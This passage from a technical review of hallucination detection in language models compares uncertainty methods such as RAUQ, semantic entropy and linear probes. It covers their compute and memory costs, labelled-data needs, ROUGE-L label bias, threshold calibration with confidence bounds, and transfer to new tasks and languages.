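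Later work has found that the gains from attention depend on the model and the task. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) tested RAUQ and a new attention-based score on Qwen2.5 7B. The new score did better than RAUQ on summarisation (0.358 against 0.332) and worse on question answering (0.372 against 0.394). Token entropy and length-normalised probability, which don't use attention, were the strongest methods on summarisation.

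*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 methods, including TokenSAR, CSL and RAUQ, on four tasks and three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The link between estimated uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The methods' rankings also changed substantially across tasks and models, although several poor methods stayed near the bottom.

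## What do these methods cost to run?

RAUQ reuses attention weights that the model has already calculated, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate several more answers to the same question. Attribution methods that remove tokens one at a time may need to run the model on hundreds of altered prompts. We can compare the compute these methods need using the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, a 400-token prompt and a 50-token answer.

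### Counting the arithmetic

A forward pass runs text through the model to compute its output probabilities. A standard rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The example model therefore needs 16 billion operations per token, or 7.2 trillion for all 450 tokens. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add only about 1% for a text this short.

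Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which works from the output back to the input. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, half for the gradients of each layer's inputs and half for the gradients of the weights. Token attribution needs only the gradients of the inputs, so if the software skips those of the weights, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

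| Method | Calculation | Extra operations | Compared with answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 multiplications and additions | about 8,000 | a billionth |
| Ten sampled answers | 10 × 50 tokens forward | 8 trillion | 1.1 times |
| One gradient attribution | 450 tokens forward and backward | 14.4 trillion | 2 times |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 × 450 tokens forward and backward | 720 trillion | 100 times |
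| Removing each prompt token in turn | 400 × 449 tokens forward | 2,874 trillion | 399 times |

The figure for ten samples assumes that the software processes the prompt once and reuses the results. If it starts again for every sample, the total rises to 72 trillion operations. Semantic entropy also requires comparing up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions, usually with a smaller model. Reuse lowers the total for token removal as well, to about 1,600 trillion operations, because removing a token doesn't affect the results for the tokens before it. That is still over 200 times as many operations as answering takes.

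The gradient figures are for attributing a single number, such as the log-probability of the whole answer. Some methods, including LRP4RAG, attribute every answer token separately. A backward pass starts from one number, so 50 answer tokens need 50 backward passes. Even if they share a forward pass, a simple gradient attribution takes about 51 times as much compute as answering, and integrated gradients about 2,550 times. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines attention, token masking and second derivatives, and its compute also grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens.

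Token removal avoids this increase. Each altered prompt gives new probabilities for all 50 answer tokens at once, so the compute required stays at 399 times. Removal therefore takes less compute than integrated gradients when every answer token needs its own attributions.

### Waiting time

Operation counts are a poor guide to how long a user waits. A model processes the whole prompt at once but generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip must load all the weights from memory for each new token. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights occupy 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can load about 3.35 trillion bytes and perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At those maximum speeds, processing the prompt takes 6 milliseconds and generating the answer takes 240, although the prompt needs eight times as much arithmetic.

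A gradient attribution works on a finished text, so it can process all 450 tokens together and could take as little as 15 milliseconds, about 6% of the time needed to answer. Removing each prompt token in turn would take at least 2.9 seconds, 12 times as long as answering rather than 399 times. Generating ten samples would take 2.4 seconds one after another but a little over 0.24 seconds together, because each load of the weights then serves all ten.

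These savings depend on the chip having spare capacity. A busy service already processes many users' questions together, so extra arithmetic is more likely to slow it down.

Methods also differ in when the score becomes available. A probe at the end of the question gives a score before the answer begins, the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues give scores during generation, and a probe on the last token gives a score as the answer ends. Sampling and attribution finish later, so the user has to either wait longer for the answer or see it before its score.

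### Memory and access

Memory can limit these methods more than computation does. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8 kilobytes, so a probe on one token needs almost no storage. Saving the hidden states of 50 answer tokens at all 32 layers takes 13 megabytes, or 26 gigabytes for 2,000 training answers. If the density method uses relative distance, it also keeps two covariance matrices for every layer. Each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, and the matrices for all 32 layers take up about 4.3 gigabytes.

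A backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer. For 450 tokens, these take up roughly 2 gigabytes, which limits how many texts a chip can process together. Computing the gradient norms of Grünefeld and colleagues also requires a gradient for every weight, and storing all these gradients at once would take another 16 gigabytes.

RAUQ, TAD and lookback ratios use attention weights, but FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up attention, works through the text in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. When a model uses FlashAttention, these methods require either a slower version of attention or a separate calculation of the weights they use. Storing every weight from 1,024 heads would take about 0.4 gigabytes for 450 tokens and 200 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens, because the table grows with the square of the text's length.

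Software for serving models to many users often returns only text and token probabilities. A developer who wants hidden states can modify that software or run the finished text through the model again in other software. The second run doubles the arithmetic, even when the probe itself adds almost none, and may require a second copy of the model in memory.

### Measured overheads

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed TAD and other detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary generation took 1.30 seconds per text on average. The table shows how much time each method added and its average prediction rejection ratio over eleven datasets. It includes three more trained detectors that use hidden states:

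- **MIND** combines the last token's hidden state with the average over the answer.
- **Sheeps** learns how much weight to give each token at several layers.
- **Factoscope** feeds features from the hidden states into several neural networks.

| Method | Added time | Average prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.06% | 0.308 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.08% | 0.499 |
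| MIND | 0.10% | 0.450 |
| TAD | 5% | 0.545 |
| Relative distance | 8% | 0.481 |
| Sheeps | 15% | 0.510 |
| Factoscope | 150% | 0.222 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 430% | 0.212 |
| Duan and colleagues' full method, five samples | 580% | 0.258 |

Lookback ratios came fairly close to TAD's accuracy and added almost no running time. Factoscope was slow and inaccurate, so a detector that uses hidden states isn't necessarily fast. The trained detectors had an advantage in the accuracy comparison because they had labelled examples from the same task, and the two sampling-based methods had none.

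In their paper on token-level density, Vazhentsev and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, H100 chips and five samples, but ordinary generation took 2.10 seconds. Density scores added 5.3% to 7.6% to that time, semantic entropy added 350%, and Duan and colleagues' full method added 700%. Azaria and Mitchell's network added 0.04%, or about 0.8 milliseconds. It added the same amount of time in the TAD tests, so the percentage is lower here only because generation took longer. The arithmetic for the density scores should add only about 1.5% in the 450-token example, so moving data probably accounts for much of the measured overhead.

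Vazhentsev and colleagues report that RAUQ adds less than 1% overhead, compared with 400% to 800% for sampling-based methods. They used one H100 and processed one text at a time.

These timings may overstate the delay from sampling and understate the delay from using attention weights. Five samples added roughly four to five times the original generation time, which suggests that they ran one after another. Generating them together would probably have been much faster. Lookback ratios need attention weights but added only 0.08% to generation time, so the baseline may already have used a version of attention that returns them. A service that normally uses FlashAttention, which doesn't return these weights, could slow down more.

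The 10-million-parameter uncertainty head of Shelmanov and colleagues needs about 20 million operations per token, by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. That is around 0.1% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs. Splitting the answer into claims, which requires another language model, probably adds the most computation.

An even cheaper option is to use only token entropies, which are available from the output probabilities. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine an answer's average token entropy with its highest:

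score = √(F(average) × F(highest))

F is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at or below a given value. If the average entropy is higher than that of 60% of the reference tokens, and the highest entropy is higher than that of 95% of them, the score is 0.75.

Across 80 combinations of models and datasets, this score had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, close to the best average of 6.16. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the best methods that use several samples. However, the formula itself adds little. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC averaged 0.665 over eight datasets, compared with 0.660 for average token entropy and, among sampling-based methods, 0.637 for semantic entropy and 0.675 for kernel language entropy. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference set and test the score, but this version used no correctness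 labels, so the overlap probably had little effect.

### Paying once or for every question

A probe takes almost no computation per question, but a developer first has to generate and label answers and then fit the probe. Generating 2,000 training answers of the size in the example takes 14.4 quadrillion operations. The same amount of computation would be enough to draw ten samples for each of 1,800 questions, or to compute token-removal attributions for five. Fitting a logistic regression takes very little computation by comparison.

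A semantic entropy probe takes more computation to train because every training question also needs ten samples. Training on 2,000 questions takes about 30 quadrillion operations in total. The probe would use less computation overall than direct sampling once the service had answered about 3,800 questions.

Labeling answers as correct or incorrect can take longer than the computation. If a person spends one minute on each answer, labeling 2,000 answers takes 33 hours. An H100 would generate those answers in 70 minutes at the 2.10 seconds per text measured in the density tests. Labels from another language model are cheaper than human labels, and cost Shelmanov and colleagues about 3 cents per answer.

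The one-time setup work matters most when a service handles few questions or changes its model often, since a new model has different hidden states and needs a new probe. For a large service, the extra time per question matters more. Over a million questions, an overhead of 8% takes as much time as answering 80,000 more questions, far more than the 2,000 answers used for training.

### Cheaper attributions

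The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for token removal is to test fewer tokens. *When the Wrong Key Wins* does this, but still needed more than half of the altered prompts. Methods like LIME, which fit a linear formula to the results of random removals, can work with 32 forward passes instead of 400, but they need a new set of passes for every answer.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a formula once and reuse it. Their method, AT2, predicts the effect of removing a token from the attention it receives:

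attribution of a token = Σ θ × a

The sum is over all attention heads. For each head, a is the attention the token receives, averaged over the answer, and θ is a learned coefficient. Different heads need different coefficients because only some of them attend to the relevant text. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances of his three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

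To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, made 32 random removals in each and measured how the answer's probability changed. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured changes. This took the equivalent of 64,000 forward passes. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 20 minutes for texts of 450 tokens.

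The accuracy tests measured how far the answer's probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. Fitting a separate formula to each answer took at least 32 forward passes to reach about the same accuracy as AT2. AT2 was consistently more accurate than gradients or a plain average of the attention heads. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the test task, so a developer may not have to retrain AT2 for every new use.

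On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B, even when it had to recalculate the attention weights, and was eight times faster than a backward pass. This suggests the backward pass took around four times as long as the forward pass, so the earlier estimates may understate how long gradient attributions take. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 takes less computation, including its training, than running 32 forward passes per answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to find which parts of a supplied text or chain of reasoning influenced an answer, and to discard irrelevant passages, but not to detect errors.

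Pramanik and colleagues tried to reduce the time and memory HETA needs by approximating its second derivatives and dividing long texts into overlapping windows. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they report that these changes cut the time for 1,000 texts from 455 to 245 seconds on an A100, and peak memory from 53 to 32 gigabytes, with little loss of accuracy. These timings are hard to believe. The full method masks every input token in turn, which for a text of 1,024 tokens would take about 20 seconds at the A100's maximum speed, even with reuse of earlier computation, yet the reported time is less than half a second per text. The paper also gives the same 455 seconds for texts half as long.

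Attributions that take more computation don't necessarily improve error detection. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in TAD with attributions from a version of integrated gradients, the detector performed about as well as before. Using both together didn't improve it either.

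## How much labelled data from the target domain do they need?

The number of labels depends on what a developer does with them. Correctness labels can serve to fit a detector, to choose a layer or attention head, to turn a score into a probability, and to set the threshold for abstaining. Methods differ in the first two uses, but even a label-free score needs labels for the last two:

| Method | Fit the detector | Choose a layer or head | Calibrate the score | Set the threshold |
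|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one hidden state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ReDeEP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Token-level density, TAD, lookback ratios | yes | no, they use all of them | yes | yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | no, it learns from sampled answers | no, it can use the same samples | yes | yes |
| Contextualized sequence likelihood (CSL) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RAUQ | no | no | yes | yes |
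| Semantic entropy, EigenScore, chain-of-embedding, attribution entropy | no | no | yes | yes |

Calibration matters only if somebody will treat the score as a probability. An EigenScore of −1.74, for example, isn't a probability. But if a developer labels 50 answers with scores near that value and 40 are right, they can reasonably give similar answers a confidence of 0.8. A probe's output already lies between 0 and 1, but it often needs the same correction.

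Choosing a probe's threshold requires answers that weren't used to fit the probe, because the probe may separate the answers it was fitted on almost perfectly, and nearly any threshold would then seem safe.

### Labels for fitting

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey and colleagues varied the number of labelled answers used to train linear probes on Qwen3 8B. Average AUROC reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 labels, and further labels brought modest gains. Probes on the last token's hidden state did well even with few examples.

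It is hard to tell from these tests exactly where the curve flattens, because each dataset had only about 200 test answers and the researchers ran this experiment once. If half the answers were right, an AUROC of 0.80 on one dataset would have a standard error of about 0.03, which could hide a slow improvement.

Their other learning curve, for probes that judged single claims in biographies written by the same model, was still rising at 256 labels. The AUROC was 0.65 with 64 labelled claims, 0.72 with 128 and 0.78 with 256. On eight other topics, the same probes improved only from 0.58 to 0.62. The model made about eight claims per biography, and claims about one person are probably related, so 256 claims may provide less information than 256 separate answers.

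CSL uses 1,000 labelled questions to choose attention heads, which is an easier problem than fitting thousands of weights. Lin and colleagues ranked Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads on validation and test questions from Natural Questions, and the two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

### When the labels are wrong

Many papers label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if the words aren't adjacent. Dividing the sequence's length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, P, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall, R. An answer usually counts as right if 2PR / (P + R) passes a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

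Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of its six words matches, so P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29, and the rule marks this correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule marks the incorrect date as correct.

How much this matters depends on the dataset. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets. ROUGE-L labels matched the person's on 95% of the answers for PopQA, 85% for TriviaQA and only 55% for SciQ. Labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used as a judge, matched on 97%, 98% and 94%. The probes also reached their highest AUROC when trained on Gemini's labels, although the comparison probably favoured those labels because Gemini also labelled the test data.

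Judging models can fail badly on other material. Gemini labelled all 104 claims about books true, so its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. A detector can't learn anything about errors from such labels. The researchers used GPT-5.4 Mini for long text instead, because it agreed better with people.

Using two judging models can make automatic labels more accurate. Lin and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 720 answers. For Natural Questions, labels on which both models agreed matched the human label 91.8% of the time, compared with about 86% for either model alone. But keeping only the answers on which the models agree also removes some of the hardest cases.

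### Length bias

Label errors are less harmful when they are unrelated to the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that such errors add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, but don't favour one method over another. If a share *a* of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share *b* of those labelled wrong are really right, then

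measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When both shares are 0.1, a method with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, so their ranking doesn't change.

The order can change if the labels and the score share a bias. For example, a test set might have six right answers, three short and three long, and four wrong answers, two short and two long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that gives short answers higher confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling rule marks every long answer wrong, three short answers remain labelled right and seven answers are labelled wrong, five of them long. The same score then has an AUROC of 0.86.

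ROUGE-L has this bias because extra words lower its precision. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of over 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. People checked 200 of Mistral 7B's answers, a sample chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a judging model disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judging model marked wrong.

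The choice of labels also changed which detector looked best. These are AUROC values for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions:

| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (effective number of dimensions in the hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (ranks answers like length-normalised probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
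| Length-normalised entropy of sampled answers | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (spread of one answer's hidden states) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity from third to fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower value. Dividing by the higher value gives a fall of 31% for perplexity and 23% for EigenScore, whose reported fall is 30.4%.

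Length probably explains much of the change for EigenScore and eRank, whose correlations with answer length were 0.89 and 0.80 for Mistral. It doesn't seem to explain the fall in perplexity's performance, because perplexity tended to be lower for Mistral's longer answers, which should have hurt its performance under ROUGE-L labels.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length alone was competitive with real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but it came last when models judged the answers.

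*The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful, even when a judge labelled the answers. On Mistral, with example answers in the prompt, the average AUROC was 0.693 for the length of one answer, 0.713 for the mean length of ten samples, 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the length of one answer did worst of the eight methods. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length can be a real signal as well as a bias. The paper also counted refusals as errors, which may have raised length's AUROC on models that refuse in full sentences.

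Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers and found that judging models and AlignScore agreed best with the human ratings. But judging models can be biased. If the same model judges the answers and helps compute the confidence score, it may make the same mistake in both and make the score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judging model against human labels before using it on a new task.

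### How many answers show that a threshold is safe?

Suppose a developer has already decided to show only answers with confidence above 0.8. The developer can estimate how often these answers are wrong by labelling some of them from questions that were not used to fit the detector.

Even if every labelled answer is right, the true error rate may be above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 answers and 0.049 for 59. So 59 accepted answers without an error are enough to claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For a rate below 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 299 answers, which is more than Srey and colleagues needed to fit a useful probe.

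All 59 must be accepted answers, meaning answers that pass the threshold. If 40% of answers pass, the model has to answer about 148 questions to produce 59 accepted ones. Only those 59 need labels, because the threshold is already fixed.

Any mistakes among the accepted answers raise the number needed. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 93 accepted answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. If the true error rate is 4%, a developer would need roughly 1,300 accepted answers for an even chance of showing this.

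These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *w* errors among *m* accepted answers, the bound is the error rate R at which *w* or fewer errors would have probability δ:

Σ C(m, k) Rᵏ (1 − R)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = δ, summing over k from 0 to w

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *m*, and δ, set to 0.05 in these examples, is the accepted risk that the true error rate is above the bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, w/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), but it is much looser when errors are rare. With no errors, it takes 600 accepted answers to bring this bound down to 5%.

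### Letting the data choose the threshold

Developers usually want the most permissive threshold that meets an error target, so they have to try several. The obvious method is to take the most permissive one whose error rate on the labelled answers is within the target. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested this with a 15% target on CoQA and on medical multiple-choice questions. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA:

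| Rule for choosing the threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate within the target | 55.8% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Hoeffding bound within the target | 30.1% | 11.1% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound within the target | 35.4% | 12.6% | 3% |
| A-CRC-QA, Lin and Dong's method | 42.6% | 14.5% | 14% |

Across both datasets and two models, the obvious method exceeded the target in 61% to 72% of the splits, compared with 1% to 3% for Clopper–Pearson. The obvious method failed this often because it favours thresholds at which the labelled answers happened to contain unusually few errors.

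A-CRC-QA adds a small safety margin to the observed errors, so the system can answer more questions than it could with a confidence bound. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of labelled questions grows. On CoQA, averaged over the two models, 100 labelled questions let the system answer 31% of new ones, and its errors exceeded the target in 26% of the splits. With 1,000 labels these figures were 46% and 13%, and with 1,500 they were 48% and 12%. More labels can therefore keep improving the threshold well after the gains from fitting a probe have slowed.

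Two very similar 2026 methods, CIC and COIN, use confidence bounds to choose a threshold from the data. Both take any uncertainty score, compute a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound at each possible threshold, and choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, CIC reports that the target is unattainable.

Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look safe by chance. A simple correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, claiming an error rate below 5% then requires 117 accepted answers without an error, instead of 59. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that CIC's guarantee holds with this correction when the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. But their implementation tries every score in the labelled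 data as a threshold and does not divide δ. They justify this by saying that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold.

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues avoid the correction by requiring every stricter threshold to pass as well. This also relies on the error rate rising as the threshold becomes more permissive. Lin and Dong point out that it may not, because accepting another right answer lowers the error rate.

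COIN's rule fails immediately if the strictest threshold accepts only one answer, because the upper bound on the error rate is then 95% even when that answer is right. The rule can work with semantic entropy because all questions whose sampled answers agree score zero, so the strictest threshold accepts them together. A probe's scores rarely tie, so a developer would have to start from a threshold that accepts enough answers.

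Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models, using semantic entropy and 100 random splits. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 11.5% of the time without a threshold. With a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 72% of the questions, with an average error rate of 4.2%. On CommonsenseQA, where it was wrong 27.1% of the time, it answered only 39%, with an error rate of 4.1%. Vicuna 7B, an older model that was wrong on 41% of those questions, never met the 5% target.

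Results near the limit suggest that the shortcut with δ matters. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna 13B had a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 splits, and its error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. Probably more than five of them exceeded the target, while the guarantee allows about five in 100. This isn't conclusive, because the splits share data and the test error is noisy.

Wang and colleagues compared COIN with conformal alignment, an earlier method that also limits the error rate among accepted answers. With a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5 14B's right answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. They also report that the Hoeffding version often kept more right answers than the Clopper–Pearson version, even though its bound is never tighter, so it can't accept more answers. The likely reason is that they counted a split as keeping nothing if its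 test error exceeded the target, which happens more often when a method comes close to the limit.

### What the bound assumes

Both guarantees assume that the labelled questions and future questions are random draws from the same source. If a shop calibrated its support system on last spring's questions and then launched a new product, customers would start asking different questions and the old bound would no longer apply. Even without such a change, the bound covers only the average over all accepted answers, so the system could meet its target overall and still be wrong far more often on one topic.

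Mistakes in the labels also make the bound less reliable. On TriviaQA, CIC counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6, and COIN used 0.7. Their bounds therefore limit the rate of answers that score below these thresholds, which aren't always the false ones. If a judge misses three errors in every 100 accepted answers, a bound of 5% on the errors it finds allows a true error rate of up to 8%. A developer can check for both problems by periodically having people label a new sample of accepted answers.

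## Does a detector still work outside the domain it was trained on?

A test is out-of-domain when its data differ from the training data, which can mean a new topic, a new task, longer answers, another language or another model. Detectors work much better under some of these changes than others. Comparing the original detector with one trained on the new domain shows how much performance is lost without labels from that domain, and comparing it with a method that needs no training shows whether it is still worth using.

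### New topics and new tasks

A detector works about as well on a new topic if the task stays the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, Tong and colleagues' word-removal detector was trained on data about scientists and did slightly better on athletes, musicians and buildings. Changing the task hurt performance much more. The detector's AUROC on DROP was 0.21 lower when it was trained on TriviaQA instead of DROP.

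Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but the output logits alone could match most of that success, so the scores are weak evidence of a general signal of truth. The probes clearly beat the logits mainly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways rather than one universal way.

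Srey and colleagues found a similar divide in *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others, some with the same answer format (short answer, yes-or-no or multiple choice) and some with a different one. The transfer scores below are AUROC for Qwen3 8B, while the in-domain scores are averages over five models, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

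| Input to the linear probe | In-domain | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the two preceding answer tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
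| Distance from correct training answers | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |

Scores for hidden states and attention features fell by at most 0.04 on a new dataset with the same format, but by 0.19 to 0.28 when the format changed. The score for internal variance, which gives the probe only the token entropy and two measures of disagreement between layers, hardly changed. With three inputs, a probe can learn little about what the answers in one task look like.

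Compressing the input doesn't guarantee good transfer, though. Probes that used the ten highest probabilities lost slightly less performance than those that used hidden states, but still ended up performing worse. Probes that used just one measure of disagreement between layers were unstable, and those trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. A probe with one input can learn little more than whether high values go with right or wrong answers, and it may learn this backwards.

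On Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed substantially. Replacing the linear probe with a larger network generally made transfer worse.

### From short answers to long ones

Obeso and colleagues found that training probes only on short answers makes them worse on long text. Srey and colleagues tested a harder version of this change to see whether existing benchmarks could replace labels from the target domain. They trained probes on about 7,000 labelled answers from all seven datasets, then used them to judge individual claims in long answers on 500 people, places, works and events.

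For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from biographies. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on biographies from that same set, followed by the average over eight other sets:

| Input and training data | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state, biographies | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Internal variance, biographies | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.66 |
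| Last token's hidden state, benchmarks | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Internal variance, benchmarks | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.66 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

On the first set of biographies, the benchmark-trained probe on internal variance scored 0.11 below the best biography-trained probe for Qwen and 0.05 below it for Gemma, and matched it for Llama. This is a good result for a probe trained without labelled claims from long answers, but token entropy did about as well with no training. Token entropy is also one of the three inputs to internal variance, so the benchmark labels may have added very little here.

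Some combinations of probe, model and test set scored close to chance or worse. The probe trained on the benchmark using lookback ratios averaged 0.49 for Gemma over the eight other sets, and the one using hidden states scored 0.47 on Llama's claims about artworks. Individual scores can be imprecise because some sets contain few false claims. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were labelled false.

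The results for the biography-trained probes also don't isolate the effect of a new topic. One of the eight other sets was also made up of biographies, but with different people and a slightly different prompt. On that set, the hidden-state probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65 for Qwen, from 0.74 to 0.56 for Gemma and from 0.66 to 0.56 for Llama, so most or all of the average drop appeared without a change of topic.

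The labels are one likely reason. GPT-5.4 Mini checked the first set of biographies against reference text and marked unsupported claims as wrong, but it had no reference text for the other sets. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as correct in the first set and 67% in the second set of biographies. The two sets may therefore differ in their standard of correctness as well as in the people they describe.

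### Why some papers report better transfer

Claims that a detector transfers well often rest on comparisons with other trained detectors. On new tasks, for example, the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues beat probes trained on correctness labels. This shows that semantic entropy is a better training target for transfer, but the probes may still have performed worse on the new tasks than on the tasks they were trained on.

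The change of task was also fairly mild. Kossen and colleagues used four question-answering datasets, so their test is closer to the middle column of the first table than to the last one. Ordinary hidden-state probes also lost little performance in that middle column.

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained detectors on nine datasets and tested them on a tenth. The density method, which combines relative distance with probability, did better than TAD and lookback ratios. But its score was over 40% lower than when it was trained and tested on the same task, and it did worse than length-normalised probability, which needs no training.

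Srey and colleagues got a much worse result for density. Its AUROC on a new format was 0.458, which is below chance, and adding the output probability raised it only to 0.515. They trained on one dataset at a time, whereas a pool of nine is more likely to include something similar to the test task. They also used a simpler version of density, without the background text that relative distance uses as a second reference.

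Short answers may also have hurt the method, which has to estimate how the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state vary together using only the tokens of correct answers. Each training set had fewer than 1,000 answers, many as short as "Answer: C", so some sets probably contained fewer than 4,096 such tokens. That is too few for a reliable estimate, and could explain why the density features were weak even in-domain.

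### Borrowing labels from another language

A developer may have plenty of labelled answers in one language and none in another. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a linear probe on a model's French answers and applied it to five other languages. The probe predicts whether an answer is correct from a weighted average of the hidden states across layers, and it learns the weight for each layer.

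The study used two sets of translated questions: MKQA, which comes from real search queries, and a version of the Global-MMLU exam questions without the answer options. The topic and format therefore stayed the same while the language changed. GPT-4.1 models labelled the answers and agreed with native speakers on about 90% of a checked sample, though the models' labels were less reliable in Japanese.

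The table compares the French-trained probe with a probe trained on each test language. The scores are AUROC for Qwen3 8B, using the last answer token. The French-trained probe scored 0.82 on MKQA and 0.78 on Global-MMLU when tested on French.

| Test language | MKQA: French labels | MKQA: own labels | Global-MMLU: French labels | Global-MMLU: own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
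| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

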